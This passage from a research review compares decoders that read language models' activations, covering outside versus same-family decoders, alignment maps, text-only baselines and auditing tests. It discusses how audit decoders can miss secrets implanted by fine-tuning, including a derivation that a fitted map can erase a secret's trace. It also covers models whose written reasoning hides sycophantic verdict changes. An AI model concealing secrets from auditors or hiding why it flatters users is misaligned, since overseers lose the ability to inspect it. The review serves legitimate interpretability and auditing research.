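| Gemma-3-4B | BERTScore | −0.004 | −0.014 to 0.006 |

Llama probably has a very small advantage, and there is no clear difference for Gemma-3-4B. The intervals account only for variation from the choice of test questions. Retraining the same pair from a different random start might also shift the scores.

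Qwen3-4B decoded other families about as well. Its BERTScore and ROUGE-L were 0.354 and 0.266 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 and 0.269 for Gemma-3-12B, and 0.377 and 0.299 for Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times its size. Using the small decoder also saved computing time. For Gemma-3-12B, each pass through the second-stage data took 11.6 GPU-hours with Qwen3-4B, compared with 26.5 when Gemma-3-12B decoded itself.

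Qwen3-4B scored higher on Llama's activations than on its own, where its BERTScore was 0.344. This doesn't show an outside model is easier to decode, because the researchers trained the Qwen-on-Qwen decoder with smaller LoRA matrices and different learning rates. Llama is also the larger model, and its activations may contain more information.

These scores don't mean the answers were usually right. The researchers had two language models judge 50 answers of each kind, apparently from Qwen3-4B decoding itself. For questions about facts, the judges found the topic at least partly right in 64 to 70 percent of answers, but the details in only 24 to 30 percent. In one case, the text said Syria was withdrawing its security forces from several places in Lebanon, but the decoder described Lebanese forces entering a refugee camp to keep out Palestinians.

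### Larger decoders

The researchers also had Qwen models of four sizes decode the same Llama activations. The table adds two measures of overlap, token F1 for words and chrF for short character sequences.

| Decoder | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | chrF | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.294 | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.368 |
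| Qwen3-14B | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject) | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.379 |

Qwen3-14B beat the subject on all four measures. Moving from the smallest Qwen decoder to the largest raised BERTScore by 0.065, more than six times the gap between Llama and Qwen3-4B. Within this range, the decoder's size mattered more than whether it was the subject model itself.

Qwen3-8B did better than Qwen3-4B on three of these measures and was only 0.001 behind on BERTScore, which is too small a difference to matter. These results contradict the paper's text, which states that Qwen3-8B did worse on all of the measures and concludes that a larger decoder doesn't guarantee better answers.

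Qwen3-8B is the fairest comparison with Llama because the two models are about the same size and their activations have the same width. Width matters because the adapter grows with the width of the decoder. If the researchers kept the same design throughout, the adapter has about 540 million parameters for either model, compared with 241 million for Qwen3-4B. Llama scored 0.003 higher than Qwen3-8B on ROUGE-L and token F1 and 0.011 higher on BERTScore, but 0.001 lower on chrF.

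By the same calculation, the adapter for Qwen3-14B has about 800 million parameters and the one for Qwen3-0.6B about 60 million. The effect of decoder size therefore includes some effect of adapter size, though probably not much. In a separate test of a simpler type of adapter, with Qwen3-4B as the decoder, versions with 100 million to just over a billion parameters all scored between 0.341 and 0.354 on BERTScore, and the largest scored lowest.

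### The same decoders under a judge

Similarity scores may hide differences in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues, some of whom had also developed UAV, later tested it on their questions about the gist and details of short texts, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Llama scored 49.2 out of 100 when decoding its own activations with UAV, compared with 43.9 for Qwen3-4B (11 percent lower) and 37.4 for Qwen3-0.6B. The gap between Llama and Qwen3-4B was no longer limited to facts, at 5.7 points for gist and 5.0 for details.

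Qwen3-4B still scored slightly higher than the activation oracle made from Llama (42.3), but lower than LatentQA (47.5). On activations from Mistral-Small-24B, a much larger model, it scored 43.3, compared with 51.6 for the LatentQA copy of Mistral. An outside decoder trained this way gives useful answers, but it trails a LatentQA copy of the subject model more clearly than the BERTScores suggested.

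In the same study, Zhao and colleagues removed this gap by changing the training. Their own method, AVPO, uses a similar adapter but never shows the decoder the question. The decoder tries to reconstruct the original text, and Qwen3-32B then answers the question from that reconstruction alone. After ordinary training, they add rounds of preference training, in which the decoder writes eight reconstructions of each text. They score these by how well they support correct answers and preserve names and numbers, then train the decoder to prefer the better ones. The table shows the judge's scores before and after these rounds.

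| Subject | Decoder | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 62.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 47.3 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 41.1 | 63.8 |

Before preference training, Qwen3-4B was 6 to 7 points behind each subject model at decoding that model's activations. Afterwards, it was ahead by 1.6 points on Llama's activations and 5.1 on Mistral's. An outside decoder can evidently recover the information that Qwen had missed.

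It is less clear that Qwen became the better decoder. Qwen3-32B answered the questions and graded the answers in both training and the final test, so the decoders may have learned what suits that model, and a smaller Qwen may be better at this than Llama or Mistral. The reconstructions also became longer and more repetitive. Between 28 and 56 percent of the final decoders' outputs were mostly repeated phrases.

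### Why Ministral failed and Qwen succeeded

The more likely reasons for Ministral's failure are in the mapping, the training and the tests. Lack of input wasn't the cause, because Ministral received the activations of every token in the text, whereas UAV's decoder received just one vector.

LatentQA normally trains its decoder with LoRA, whose low-rank updates can't rotate the whole activation space. A decoder copied from the subject model doesn't need such a rotation, but Ministral may have needed something like one. UAV translates Llama's activations with an adapter whose first matrix can act on all 4,096 of their dimensions. The lack of an adapter could explain much of Ministral's failure, but neither team tested this by giving Ministral one.

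The mapping may not need to be as large as UAV's. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) connected several models through a shared space, using linear adapters for each model and two small networks common to all of them. They sent activations from five models through this space to an existing, unmodified decoder for Qwen2.5-7B. To see how much information survived, they trained a classifier to recognize nine kinds of text, such as mathematics or toxic comments, from the decoder's descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations.

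The classifier was right 95.3 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B. For the other models, accuracy ranged from 84.9 percent for OLMo-2-7B to 94.4 percent for SmolLM2-1.7B. Guessing would give 11.1 percent. Llama-3.2-3B reached 91.1 percent, slightly more than Qwen3-4B's 90.2 percent, so being in the decoder's family gave no visible advantage. However, telling nine kinds of text apart is much easier than naming a currency, and a decoder could succeed at it while getting most details wrong.

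The amount of training data also differed greatly. The LatentQA dataset has 16,732 examples, while UAV used hundreds of thousands of texts and then nearly a million questions. UAV's scores generally rose as the number of questions increased from 200,000 to 951,000, but even the smallest set was 12 times the size of LatentQA's. A copy of Llama can learn to decode Llama from 16,732 examples because it can already process vectors close to the subject's, whereas Ministral had to learn what unfamiliar vectors mean from the same examples.

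Perhaps the most important difference is that UAV's test questions came from the same sources as its training questions, while Ministral was tested on tasks its training had not covered. UAV also does badly on unfamiliar tasks. Its BERTScore on facts was 0.143 when its training included no questions about facts, compared with 0.361 when it did. Ministral's reasonable answers to LatentQA-style questions fit the same pattern, as does the Qwen decoder that did well on SAE features but failed on whole activations.

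The failure still matters. Copies of Llama and Ministral trained on the same small dataset still answered about 60 percent of the unfamiliar questions about their own activations. Under those conditions, a copy's training carried over to new tasks, unlike the outsider's. This difference may matter more than a small gap on familiar questions, because an auditor often can't train on the kind of secret a model might be hiding. UAV didn't test whether its much larger training set would let Qwen answer the six attribute questions.

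Differences in scoring explain less of the contrast. Ministral got no credit for near misses, while UAV's measures give partial credit. But the copies of Llama and Ministral scored well under the same strict rule, and Zhao and colleagues' judge, which checked answers against the original text, still gave Qwen most of Llama's score.

Qwen3-14B wrote the questions and reference answers for both UAV and the later study, which may also bias the comparison. A Qwen decoder may imitate that model's wording more easily, which would raise its ROUGE-L and BERTScore even if it extracted no more from the activation. Llama trained on the same answers, so it could have learned the style too. Still, every outside decoder in these two studies was a Qwen model, and a test with Ministral or Gemma as the decoder would show whether the small gap depends on using Qwen.

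Some pairs of models may also be harder to connect than others. Before their main experiments, Kim and colleagues tested how well a linear map could match each candidate model's activations to Llama-3.2-3B's. The map had to pick out the activation for the same text from 4,096 possibilities. It succeeded at least 90 percent of the time for some models and at most 5 percent for the rest, and the researchers continued only with the first group. Their results, like UAV's, are therefore evidence only that decoding across families can work for some pairs of models.

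## How much of the gap closes when the two spaces are aligned?

Decoders from different models usually differ in several ways, including their knowledge, their size and how they arrange their activations. Measuring the effect of arrangement alone requires keeping the decoder the same and changing only how well the subject model's vectors fit its space. Belinda Li and colleagues came closest to this when they trained Llama-3.1-70B twice to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, using a different projection between the two models each time. The better projection closed most of the gap to a decoder copied from the subject on SAE features, and a little over half of it on whole activations.

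### One decoder, two projections

In one version, the projection for each of the subject's layers started random. In the other, the team ran both models on ordinary web text, without using feature descriptions, and chose the projection that brought the subject's activations closest, on average, to the 70B model's activations for the same tokens. Both versions then had the same training on descriptions.

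The last column of the table shows how far the fitted projection moved the score from the random version's level toward the copy's. For example, the figure for whole activations is $(33.8 - 12.6)/(49.7 - 12.6)$, or 57 percent.

| Test | 70B, random projection | 70B, fitted projection | Copy of the subject | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out features (judge) | 63.9 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 83% |
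| Held-out features (simulator) | 39.5 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 102% |
| Whole activations (simulator) | 12.6 | 33.8 | 49.7 | 57% |
| Activation differences (simulator) | 12.2 | 20.6 | 32.0 | 42% |

The copy in the table was fully fine-tuned, while the 70B model was trained only with LoRA. When the 70B model is compared with a copy also trained with LoRA, the shares are 84, 93, 56 and 39 percent.

The 70B model had the same knowledge in both versions, so knowledge can't explain the difference. Lost information probably can't either, because a random map into a space twice as wide keeps different vectors different and roughly preserves the angles between them. With the random projection, the 70B model scored below Qwen3-8B on held-out features (63.9 against 70.3) and whole activations (12.6 against 21.1). Full fine-tuning may have helped Qwen, but the 70B model evidently gained little from having nearly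 the same training as the subject while the vectors were in an unfamiliar form.

The random projection was at a disadvantage, though, because the team trained the projections through low-rank updates, like the rest of the 70B model. A projection that started out random therefore had to stay mostly random. Full training might have improved it and reduced the fitted projection's advantage.

Some of the gain on whole activations may also come from the data used to fit the projection. The team fitted it to whole activations from the same collection of web text later used for the test, whereas the random projection had only processed single features.

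It is unclear what causes the remaining gap, because the fit was probably far from perfect and a better one might close more of it. The team's formula pairs layers with the same number, but the subject has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80. If the team followed the formula literally, it matched the subject's last layer to one less than halfway up the larger model. In the Patchscopes experiments, maps between sibling models worked best at matching depths. On whole activations, the fitted version scored below the baseline that copies the description of the nearest training feature (38.9).

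### Similarity and accuracy

Belinda Li and colleagues also checked whether decoders with activations more like the subject's give better descriptions. They measured similarity in two ways. Dot-product similarity compares the two models' activations for the same token at the same layer:

$$s_{\text{dot}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,t}\,\langle h^*_{\ell,t}(x),\, h_{\ell,t}(x)\rangle.$$

Here $h^*$ is the decoder's activation and $h$ is the subject's. The team reports the results as percentages, so it presumably scaled the vectors to unit length first. The other measure, pattern similarity, uses the subject's SAE features. For each feature $v$, the team took the texts that activate it most strongly and calculated the correlation, across tokens, between the feature's activity in the two models:

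$$s_{\text{pattern}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,v}\,\mathbb{E}_{x|v}\,\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h^*_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle,\ \langle h_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle\big).$$

| Decoder | Pattern similarity to the subject | Dot-product similarity to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 54.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% |

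On whole activations, the decoders' scores follow this order exactly, with the subject's own copy slightly ahead of Llama-3-8B. The pattern is less regular elsewhere. By simulator score, for instance, the 70B model described held-out features as well as the subject's copy did, despite its much lower similarity.

Five decoders, four of them Llama models, are too few to show that similarity is the cause. The models with the most similar activations also have the most similar weights and training data, so any of these could explain the ranking. The comparison of the two projections is better evidence because it changes only the mapping, not the model. Similarity also can't be the whole explanation, because on Gemma-2-9B the chat version clearly beat the subject's own copy, which is the most similar decoder possible.

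Both measures compare raw coordinates, so Qwen's score of almost zero can't distinguish two spaces with nothing in common from two that differ by a rotation. In the earlier example with Paris and Rome, each city's vectors in the two models have a dot product of exactly zero, even though a quarter turn aligns the spaces perfectly. The team measured the 70B model after fitting a projection but apparently measured Qwen without one, so the two rows aren't comparable.

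A fairly simple mapping can connect the Qwen and Llama families. Kim and colleagues added Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B to their shared space by training only linear adapters for each. Given one model's activation for a text, they could then find another model's activation for the same text among 3,600 candidates at least 99.9 percent of the time. Picking one text out of 3,600 takes much less detail than describing it, so the mapping may still lose a lot of detail.

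### How a shared space saves training data

A copy of the subject also learns to decode from fewer examples. Belinda Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 1,024 of the subject's features per layer, or 0.8 percent of the full set. The table shows the share of its final score that each method had reached by then.

| Method | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Whole activations | Activation differences |
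|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the subject) | 71% | 80% | 89% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35% | 24% | 46% | 66% |
| Nearest training feature | 55% | 56% | 55% | 75% |

These percentages understate the gap because Llama's final scores were also higher. Converting the percentages back to judge scores gives Llama about 54 points on held-out features and Qwen about 25. Qwen's score is lower than the 32 points from copying the nearest feature's description.

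Training on the full set reduced Llama's lead on held-out features from about 30 points to 6, but its lead on whole activations fell only from about 35 points to 29. The additional examples helped Qwen much more with features, the kind of vector it was trained on, than with whole activations, which it had never seen.

A simple calculation shows why an outside model might need more examples. Suppose that the outside model has to learn a matrix $\Pi$ that turns each of the subject's feature directions $d_i$ into its own direction $e_i$ for the same meaning. Each training feature then gives one condition, $\Pi d_i = e_i$. If $N$ is any matrix for which $N d_i = 0$ for every training feature, then

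$$(\Pi + N)\,d_i = e_i$$

as well, so the examples can't distinguish $\Pi$ from $\Pi + N$. With 1,024 features in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the examples leave the mapping undetermined along at least 3,072 directions. A copy of the subject has no such mapping to learn.

Real training is harder than this in one respect, because a written description specifies $e_i$ only loosely. But a decoder may be able to combine examples from different layers, and probably fewer than 4,096 directions matter, both of which would make the task easier.

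Matched activations are a much easier way to learn the mapping, because every token of ordinary text supplies an exact target. Kim and colleagues tested how many matched positions they needed to add OLMo-2-7B, whose activations also have 4,096 entries. They found the right text 88 to 90 percent of the time with 3,000 positions and 99.6 percent of the time with 10,000. Using up to 100,000 made no real difference. If alignment is what an outside decoder lacks, most of the extra data it needs could be unlabelled text.

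Belinda Li and colleagues did not test Qwen with a fitted projection and only 1,024 features per layer. They also measured learning from small samples with only one subject model. Without the same curves for a Qwen subject, we can't rule out that Llama simply learns this task from fewer examples, whichever model it describes.

### Aligning first and training the decoder later

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV) aligns the models differently. Its warm-up stage trains the adapter to make the frozen decoder reproduce the input text, without comparing the subject's activations with the decoder's.

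Versions without the warm-up scored lower on every measure, both with about 500,000 training questions and with 951,000. The difference was larger with more questions, which is surprising if the main benefit of alignment is to save training data. Perhaps the warm-up leads to a mapping that training on questions alone doesn't find. But the warm-up also trains the adapter on hundreds of thousands of extra texts, and the other versions did not get an equal amount of extra training, so the improvement may come partly from more training rather than from alignment.

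Without task training, adding the warmed-up adapter to the decoder raised scores only modestly above those of the decoder alone. The decoder also needed training on questions about facts, even though its adapter had been trained to reproduce texts full of facts. Adding this training later, without a new warm-up, raised the decoder's BERTScore on facts from 0.143 to 0.366, but its score on its original tasks fell from 0.314 to 0.195.

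The researchers also tested adapter-only transfer, their term for reusing a trained decoder on a new subject model. They trained Qwen3-4B to decode its own activations, froze it, and then trained an adapter from scratch for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the decoder had learned something specific to Qwen's activations, it should have done badly on Llama's.

The reused decoder did fairly well, with a BERTScore of 0.346 on Llama's activations, compared with 0.369 for a Qwen3-4B decoder trained on Llama from the start. The loss of 0.023 is small, but it is more than twice the gap between the decoder trained on Llama and a copy of Llama used as the decoder (0.379). Scores fell by 0.032 on questions about things like tone and topic, 0.021 on facts and 0.011 on summaries.

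In the opposite direction, a decoder trained on Llama and reused for Qwen scored 0.347, versus 0.344 for one trained on Qwen throughout. The 0.003 difference means little because the decoder trained on Qwen throughout had smaller LoRA matrices.

Much of what a decoder learns therefore seems to carry over to another subject model once a new adapter translates the vectors. But the adapter is so large that this is only weak evidence that the two models' spaces have nearly the same geometry.

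### Simple maps between other models

Evidence about the geometry has to come from smaller maps, which researchers have used to move probes and steering vectors between models. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior.

Aligning the two spaces often works when the models belong to the same family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a linear map can transfer probes and steering vectors between the 2-billion and 9-billion versions of Gemma 2, including a steering vector that changes the language of the model's reply. Sparse autoencoders did not transfer without further training. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses an affine map to steer large models with vectors from smaller ones.

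Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested affine maps between chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted the maps on 12,800 short texts from Wikipedia, then moved probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between every pair of models in both directions, for 12 tests.

They compared each transferred probe with the target model's own probe. If $R$ is a probe's AUC, the share that survives the transfer is

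$$\rho = \frac{R_{\text{transferred}} - \tfrac12}{R_{\text{own}} - \tfrac12}.$$

For the probes, this share was between 81 and 91 percent in all 12 tests. Steering vectors kept between 44 and 93 percent of their effect, and kept less than the probes in 11 of the 12 tests. Nine of the tests were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, so they describe the difference as a tendency.

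The steering result is probably more relevant to activation decoding than the probe result, because an injected vector has to have the right effect on everything the decoder computes afterwards, while a probe only needs a map that preserves one direction.

The maps accounted for 48 to 70 percent of the variation in the target model's activations on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 percent on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. A map fitted on encyclopedia articles may therefore be less accurate on the material an auditor most wants to decode.

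Another limitation is that most mappings pair each layer with just one layer of the other model. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps that can combine several layers, using 42 ordered pairs of models from three families. The closest match to a mapped activation came from the correct prompt, out of 300 test prompts, 81 to 85 percent of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes. When they instead paired each layer with one at the same relative depth, accuracy was 69 to 76 percent. Combining layers helped most when the two models came from different families. A decoder that receives an activation from a single layer may therefore miss information that models in its own family would represent at that depth.

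*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) concludes that a rotation approximately aligns language and vision models' vectors for individual concepts. However, decoders also have to handle whole activations, which combine many concepts.

Simple maps still work poorly between some pairs of models. In a small, informal test in 2026, a newcomer to interpretability compared models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia families. A linear map from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to the 3-billion-parameter one preserved 93 percent of a next-token probe's accuracy. A sentiment probe transferred from Gemma-2-2B to Qwen2.5-1.5B did no better than guessing, while a sports news probe transferred between the same two models was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

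The much better sentiment results in Sadeghi and Becker's study may be due to larger models. The choice of models could also be responsible, because the informal test moved probes between only one pair of families. Sudakov and colleagues likewise got their weakest results from pairs that included Gemma-2-2B, and Kim and colleagues rejected some models altogether during screening. A decoder that fails on one outside subject may therefore succeed on another with the same training.

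### What a fitted map can lose

The best-fitting map from the subject's activations to the decoder's keeps the parts of the subject's vector that help predict the decoder's activation for the same text. Anything peculiar to the subject does not help with that prediction, so the map may discard it, which matters for audits.

Suppose again that a subject's activations are $u(x) + c$, where $u(x)$ depends on the text and $c$ is the constant trace of a secret. An affine map turns them into

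$$A\,(u(x) + c) + b = A\,u(x) + (b + Ac).$$

If researchers fit the map on this subject's activations, the fit will set $b$ so that the final bracket has the value that best matches the decoder, whatever $c$ is. The decoder then receives the same vectors as it would from a subject without the secret. Fitting the map on the original model before its fine-tuning would avoid this cancellation, just as oracles trained on the original model were better at finding secrets. The map would still have to preserve the direction of $c$.

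Kim and colleagues' experiments suggest that translation does favor what the models have in common. They took an activation from halfway through one model, translated it, and used another model's upper layers to finish the computation. The result matched the second model's usual next token 72 to 88 percent of the time, which was 7.5 to 27.2 points more often than the two models normally agree. It matched the first model's token about as often as the two models normally agree. When Qwen's layers finished a computation that Llama had begun, the output identified the model as Qwen. The translated vector evidently carried information about the text better than information about the first model's response to it, though that model may not have determined its next token by the halfway point.

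UAV avoids this particular loss because its warm-up targets the subject's input text rather than the decoder's activations. But a secret that exists only in the subject's weights won't appear in that text either.

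## Does a high score show that the decoder read the activations?

Most of the test questions so far have answers that follow from the subject's input text. A decoder can answer them by recovering part of that text from the activations and using knowledge from its own training. An outside decoder can therefore score as well as a copy of the subject even if it has recovered only text. A copy also has the shortcut seen in the patching and hint tasks. Because it shares the subject's knowledge and mistakes, it can often predict the subject's answers while reading very little from the activations.

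### A question about currency

In one test, the subject processes a phrase about the back of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the decoder has to name the official currency. The decoder can answer correctly by finding only "New Zealand" in the activations, because it can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge.

The LatentQA decoder that Millicent Li and colleagues trained seems to have worked this way. It answered that New Zealand's official currency was the "New Zealand fifty-cent coin", a phrase from the subject's text. When the researchers asked for the "monetary unit" instead, it gave the New Zealand dollar. When they added that the currency must be the shekel, it agreed, so a question's wording can also override the activations.

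Suppose that a decoder recovers the country with probability $r$ and knows a recovered country's currency with probability $k$. If it doesn't recover the country, it guesses correctly with probability $g$. Its expected score is

$$rk + (1-r)g.$$

This formula doesn't include the subject's knowledge of currencies. When $r$ is close to 1, the score is close to $k$, which is what the decoder would score if it had the text.

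### Answering from the text alone

To find out how much of a score the text can explain, Millicent Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the original text and the question, without the activations. They also tried text inversion, in which one copy of Llama reconstructed the text from the activations and an ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone. The table shows accuracy in percent on the six attribute tasks.

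| Task | Original text only | LatentQA | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 82 | 79 | 82 |
| Food's country of origin | 58 | 45 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 59 | 66 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 76 | 84 | 76 |
| Product's maker | 67 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 43 | 41 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 64 | 64 |

LatentQA did significantly better than the text-only baseline on the two tasks about athletes and significantly worse on the one about food. For Ministral, the text-only baseline averaged 68 percent and LatentQA 61 percent. Only the first 20 tokens of each answer counted, which might have lowered the baseline's score because ordinary chat models tend to be wordy.

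A decoder that recovered the text perfectly and read nothing else would also score about 64 percent, so these tasks can't show whether LatentQA does more than recover the text. Equal averages don't prove that it works by recovering the text either, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways. LatentQA's lead of 7 or 8 points on athletes might come from information in the activations, or just from its training in giving short answers.

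### How much text the activations hold

The inverter learned from 8.8 million web passages, none from the attribute tasks. It reproduced the test inputs almost word for word from the layer-15 activations of every token. Its BLEU score, which measures the overlap of short word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100, was 95.

Reconstruction from one activation was much worse, with a BLEU score of 6 for Llama and 13 for T5-Base, an older and much smaller model. T5-Base usually produced the right kind of sentence but got the details wrong. For example, it changed a team's 2005 move to Pizza Hut Park into a move to the Emirates Stadium in the same year. Even so, Llama answered about 30 percent of the attribute questions correctly from these rough reconstructions. Patchscopes scored just under 10 percent with one activation from the same layer and one attempt.

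Results from Millicent Li and colleagues include exceptions to their claim that inversion always wins when both methods use only layer 15. On athletes' positions, for instance, LatentQA scored 68 percent and inversion 58 percent.

Text inversion is still a form of reading, because the decoder receives the text only through the activations and has to interpret the subject model's vectors to recover anything. But inversion can't reveal what information the subject model has stored about the text or what it has computed from it.

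There is also a limit on what an unchanged subject's activations could add for a copy. If the subject has weights $\theta$ and processes text $x$, its activations are

$$h = F_\theta(x),$$

where $F$ is a fixed computation. A copy that has $x$ can compute $h$ for itself, so $h$ contains nothing that is out of its reach. For activations to supply something more, the researchers must withhold part of the text, as Pan and colleagues did with hidden personas, or change the subject's weights.

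### Invented people with invented tastes

Millicent Li and colleagues wrote profiles of 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favorite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. They then fine-tuned a subject model on 500 biographies and interviews per person. The decoder had no training on these people. In the test, the subject model received only "My name is" and a name, and the decoder had to supply that person's attributes.

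The profiles came in three versions. In the first, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the attributes are shuffled among the people, so Aziz is French and skis. In the third, everything is invented, as with Gravos Brixuna, who comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table shows average accuracy over the six attributes, in percent, with Llama as both subject and decoder.

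| Profiles | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the name | 15.2 | 22.7 | 32.7 |
| Shuffled | 1.2 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| Invented | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decoders did well only when the name was a clue to the answer. On the shuffled profiles, 3 percent of LatentQA's answers matched the country that the subject had learned, and 94 percent matched the country that originally went with the name, so its answers evidently came from the names. Patchscopes' 11.8 percent came mostly from questions about sports and board games, where it had 32 attempts and there were few likely answers. An ordinary Llama with 32 attempts and no activations did nearly as well on those two attributes.

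When asked directly about the invented facts, the subject gave the right answer 50 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, so a failure to learn them doesn't explain the zeros. But the facts may not have been in the activations that the decoder received. "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't mention sport, and the subject might retrieve Zephyrball only when a question requires it. The decoder would also have to produce a word that it had never seen. So even a decoder that read the activations faithfully could have scored zero.

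The reverse experiment is harder to dismiss. The researchers trained the decoder on the invented facts and used an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on them, as the subject. A decoder that relied only on the activations should have found none of these facts, but LatentQA gave the expected favorite food 45 percent of the time and averaged 27 percent over the six attributes. Patchscopes averaged 37 percent. This version had at most ten possible answers per attribute, so guessing would be right about a tenth of the time, or more often if some answers were common. LatentQA's 12 percent on countries may be guessing, but its 45 percent on foods is well above chance.

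When the subject had learned the facts too, LatentQA averaged 24 percent, slightly less than when the subject knew nothing. The comparison is rough because the 24 percent is for people held out of the decoder's own training, but there is no sign that the subject's knowledge helped.

Millicent Li and colleagues also found a way that a same-model decoder could get answers without interpreting the activation. They gave the subject a description of a person from the shuffled profiles, ending with "Their name is". They then injected the last token's activation into the same layer of a decoder that had learned the same names with different attributes. With activations from the last few layers, the decoder gave part of the right name up to 14 percent of the time, but never the full name. The subject was about to write the first name, and the researchers think the decoder's remaining layers, which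 were nearly the same as the subject's, finished computing it. They recommend checking such results with a decoder from another family, which would not share those layers.

### The reply from activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test, with 100 people, shuffled attributes and 50,000 training texts. The subject models were fine-tuned copies of the original models, and the oracles had trained only on the originals. Across the open models, accuracy was about 5 percent for untrained decoders and about 14 percent for fully trained oracles. The Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle reached 35 percent, but its choice of training data made no clear difference.

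Many attributes belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so a decoder that always gave the same answer would usually score 3 to 5 percent. The untrained decoders were therefore close to guessing. The oracles' score of 14 percent suggests they picked up some of what the subjects had learned, though they still missed the large majority of the facts.

This 14 percent is more fairly compared with LatentQA's 3.5 percent on shuffled profiles than with the zeros, because Karvonen and colleagues used real foods, sports and countries. The decoder already had words for these, and probably directions too, but it had neither for Zephyrball. Training probably explains part of the difference between 14 and 3.5 percent. For Qwen3-8B, an oracle trained only on the LatentQA data did poorly on these questions, and the wider mixture of training data brought large gains.

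How the subject models learned the facts may also matter. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs to respond to a person's name with a biography, which favored retrieving the facts as soon as the name appeared. The other team trained theirs on running text.

It is unclear how high a perfect reader of the activations would score. The fine-tuned subjects answered over 80 percent of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50 percent. Facts that a model can recall only when asked one kind of question may not be clearly present in its activations. In the earlier study, a linear probe averaged only 25 percent on the version with ten possible answers. However, the oracles for Llama and Qwen did better on the yes-or-no questions than the subjects did.

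### One text, three secrets

A stronger control keeps the text and the decoder the same and changes only the subject model. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used this control in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. A natural language autoencoder is a newer kind of decoder that learns to describe an activation well enough for a second network to rebuild it from the description. The team used four of these decoders, each trained on a different open model, and applied them without further training to fine-tuned versions of those models. Each version hid one secret word (moon, ship or snow).

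The prompts were identical for all three versions and contained none of the secret words. When the decoder read the activations, it named the secret word of the version it was reading at 12 to 25 percent of token positions and another version's at no more than 2.8 percent. Neither text inversion nor the decoder's own knowledge can explain this difference, because the text and the decoder were the same for all three versions of each model.

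The result shows that decoders can read something fine-tuning added to the weights. But the subjects were trained to hint at a single word, which may leave an unusually strong trace.

### Ordinary models and harder questions

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the oracles released by Karvonen's team on ordinary Qwen3 models, mostly the 32-billion-parameter version, and deliberately avoided models with implanted secrets. They designed three of their tasks so that recovering nearby text would not help, and the oracles did badly on all three.

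In the first task, the subject was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any steps, and the oracle had to predict the number. The oracle gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers didn't check whether the right number was among the oracle's next most likely answers.

The second task was about sycophancy, which here means changing an answer to suit the user. The subject judged everyday ethical dilemmas, and a hint about the user's opinion reliably reversed its verdict. Its written reasoning supported the new verdict without mentioning the user. Given the activations from the whole reply, the oracle separated these cases from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe reached 0.77, but the team tested it on the same examples they used to train it, so its AUC on new examples is probably lower.

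*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor results like this one come largely from poor calibration. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, but their probabilities for "Yes" and "No" still vary with the activations. On a similar sycophancy task, the original oracle was right 50 percent of the time but had an AUC of 0.83.

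This explains the earlier result only if Jakkli and colleagues calculated their AUC from the oracle's yes-or-no answers instead of its probabilities. The 0.83 also needs a text-only comparison, because reasoning that defends the user's opinion may differ noticeably from the subject's usual reasoning.

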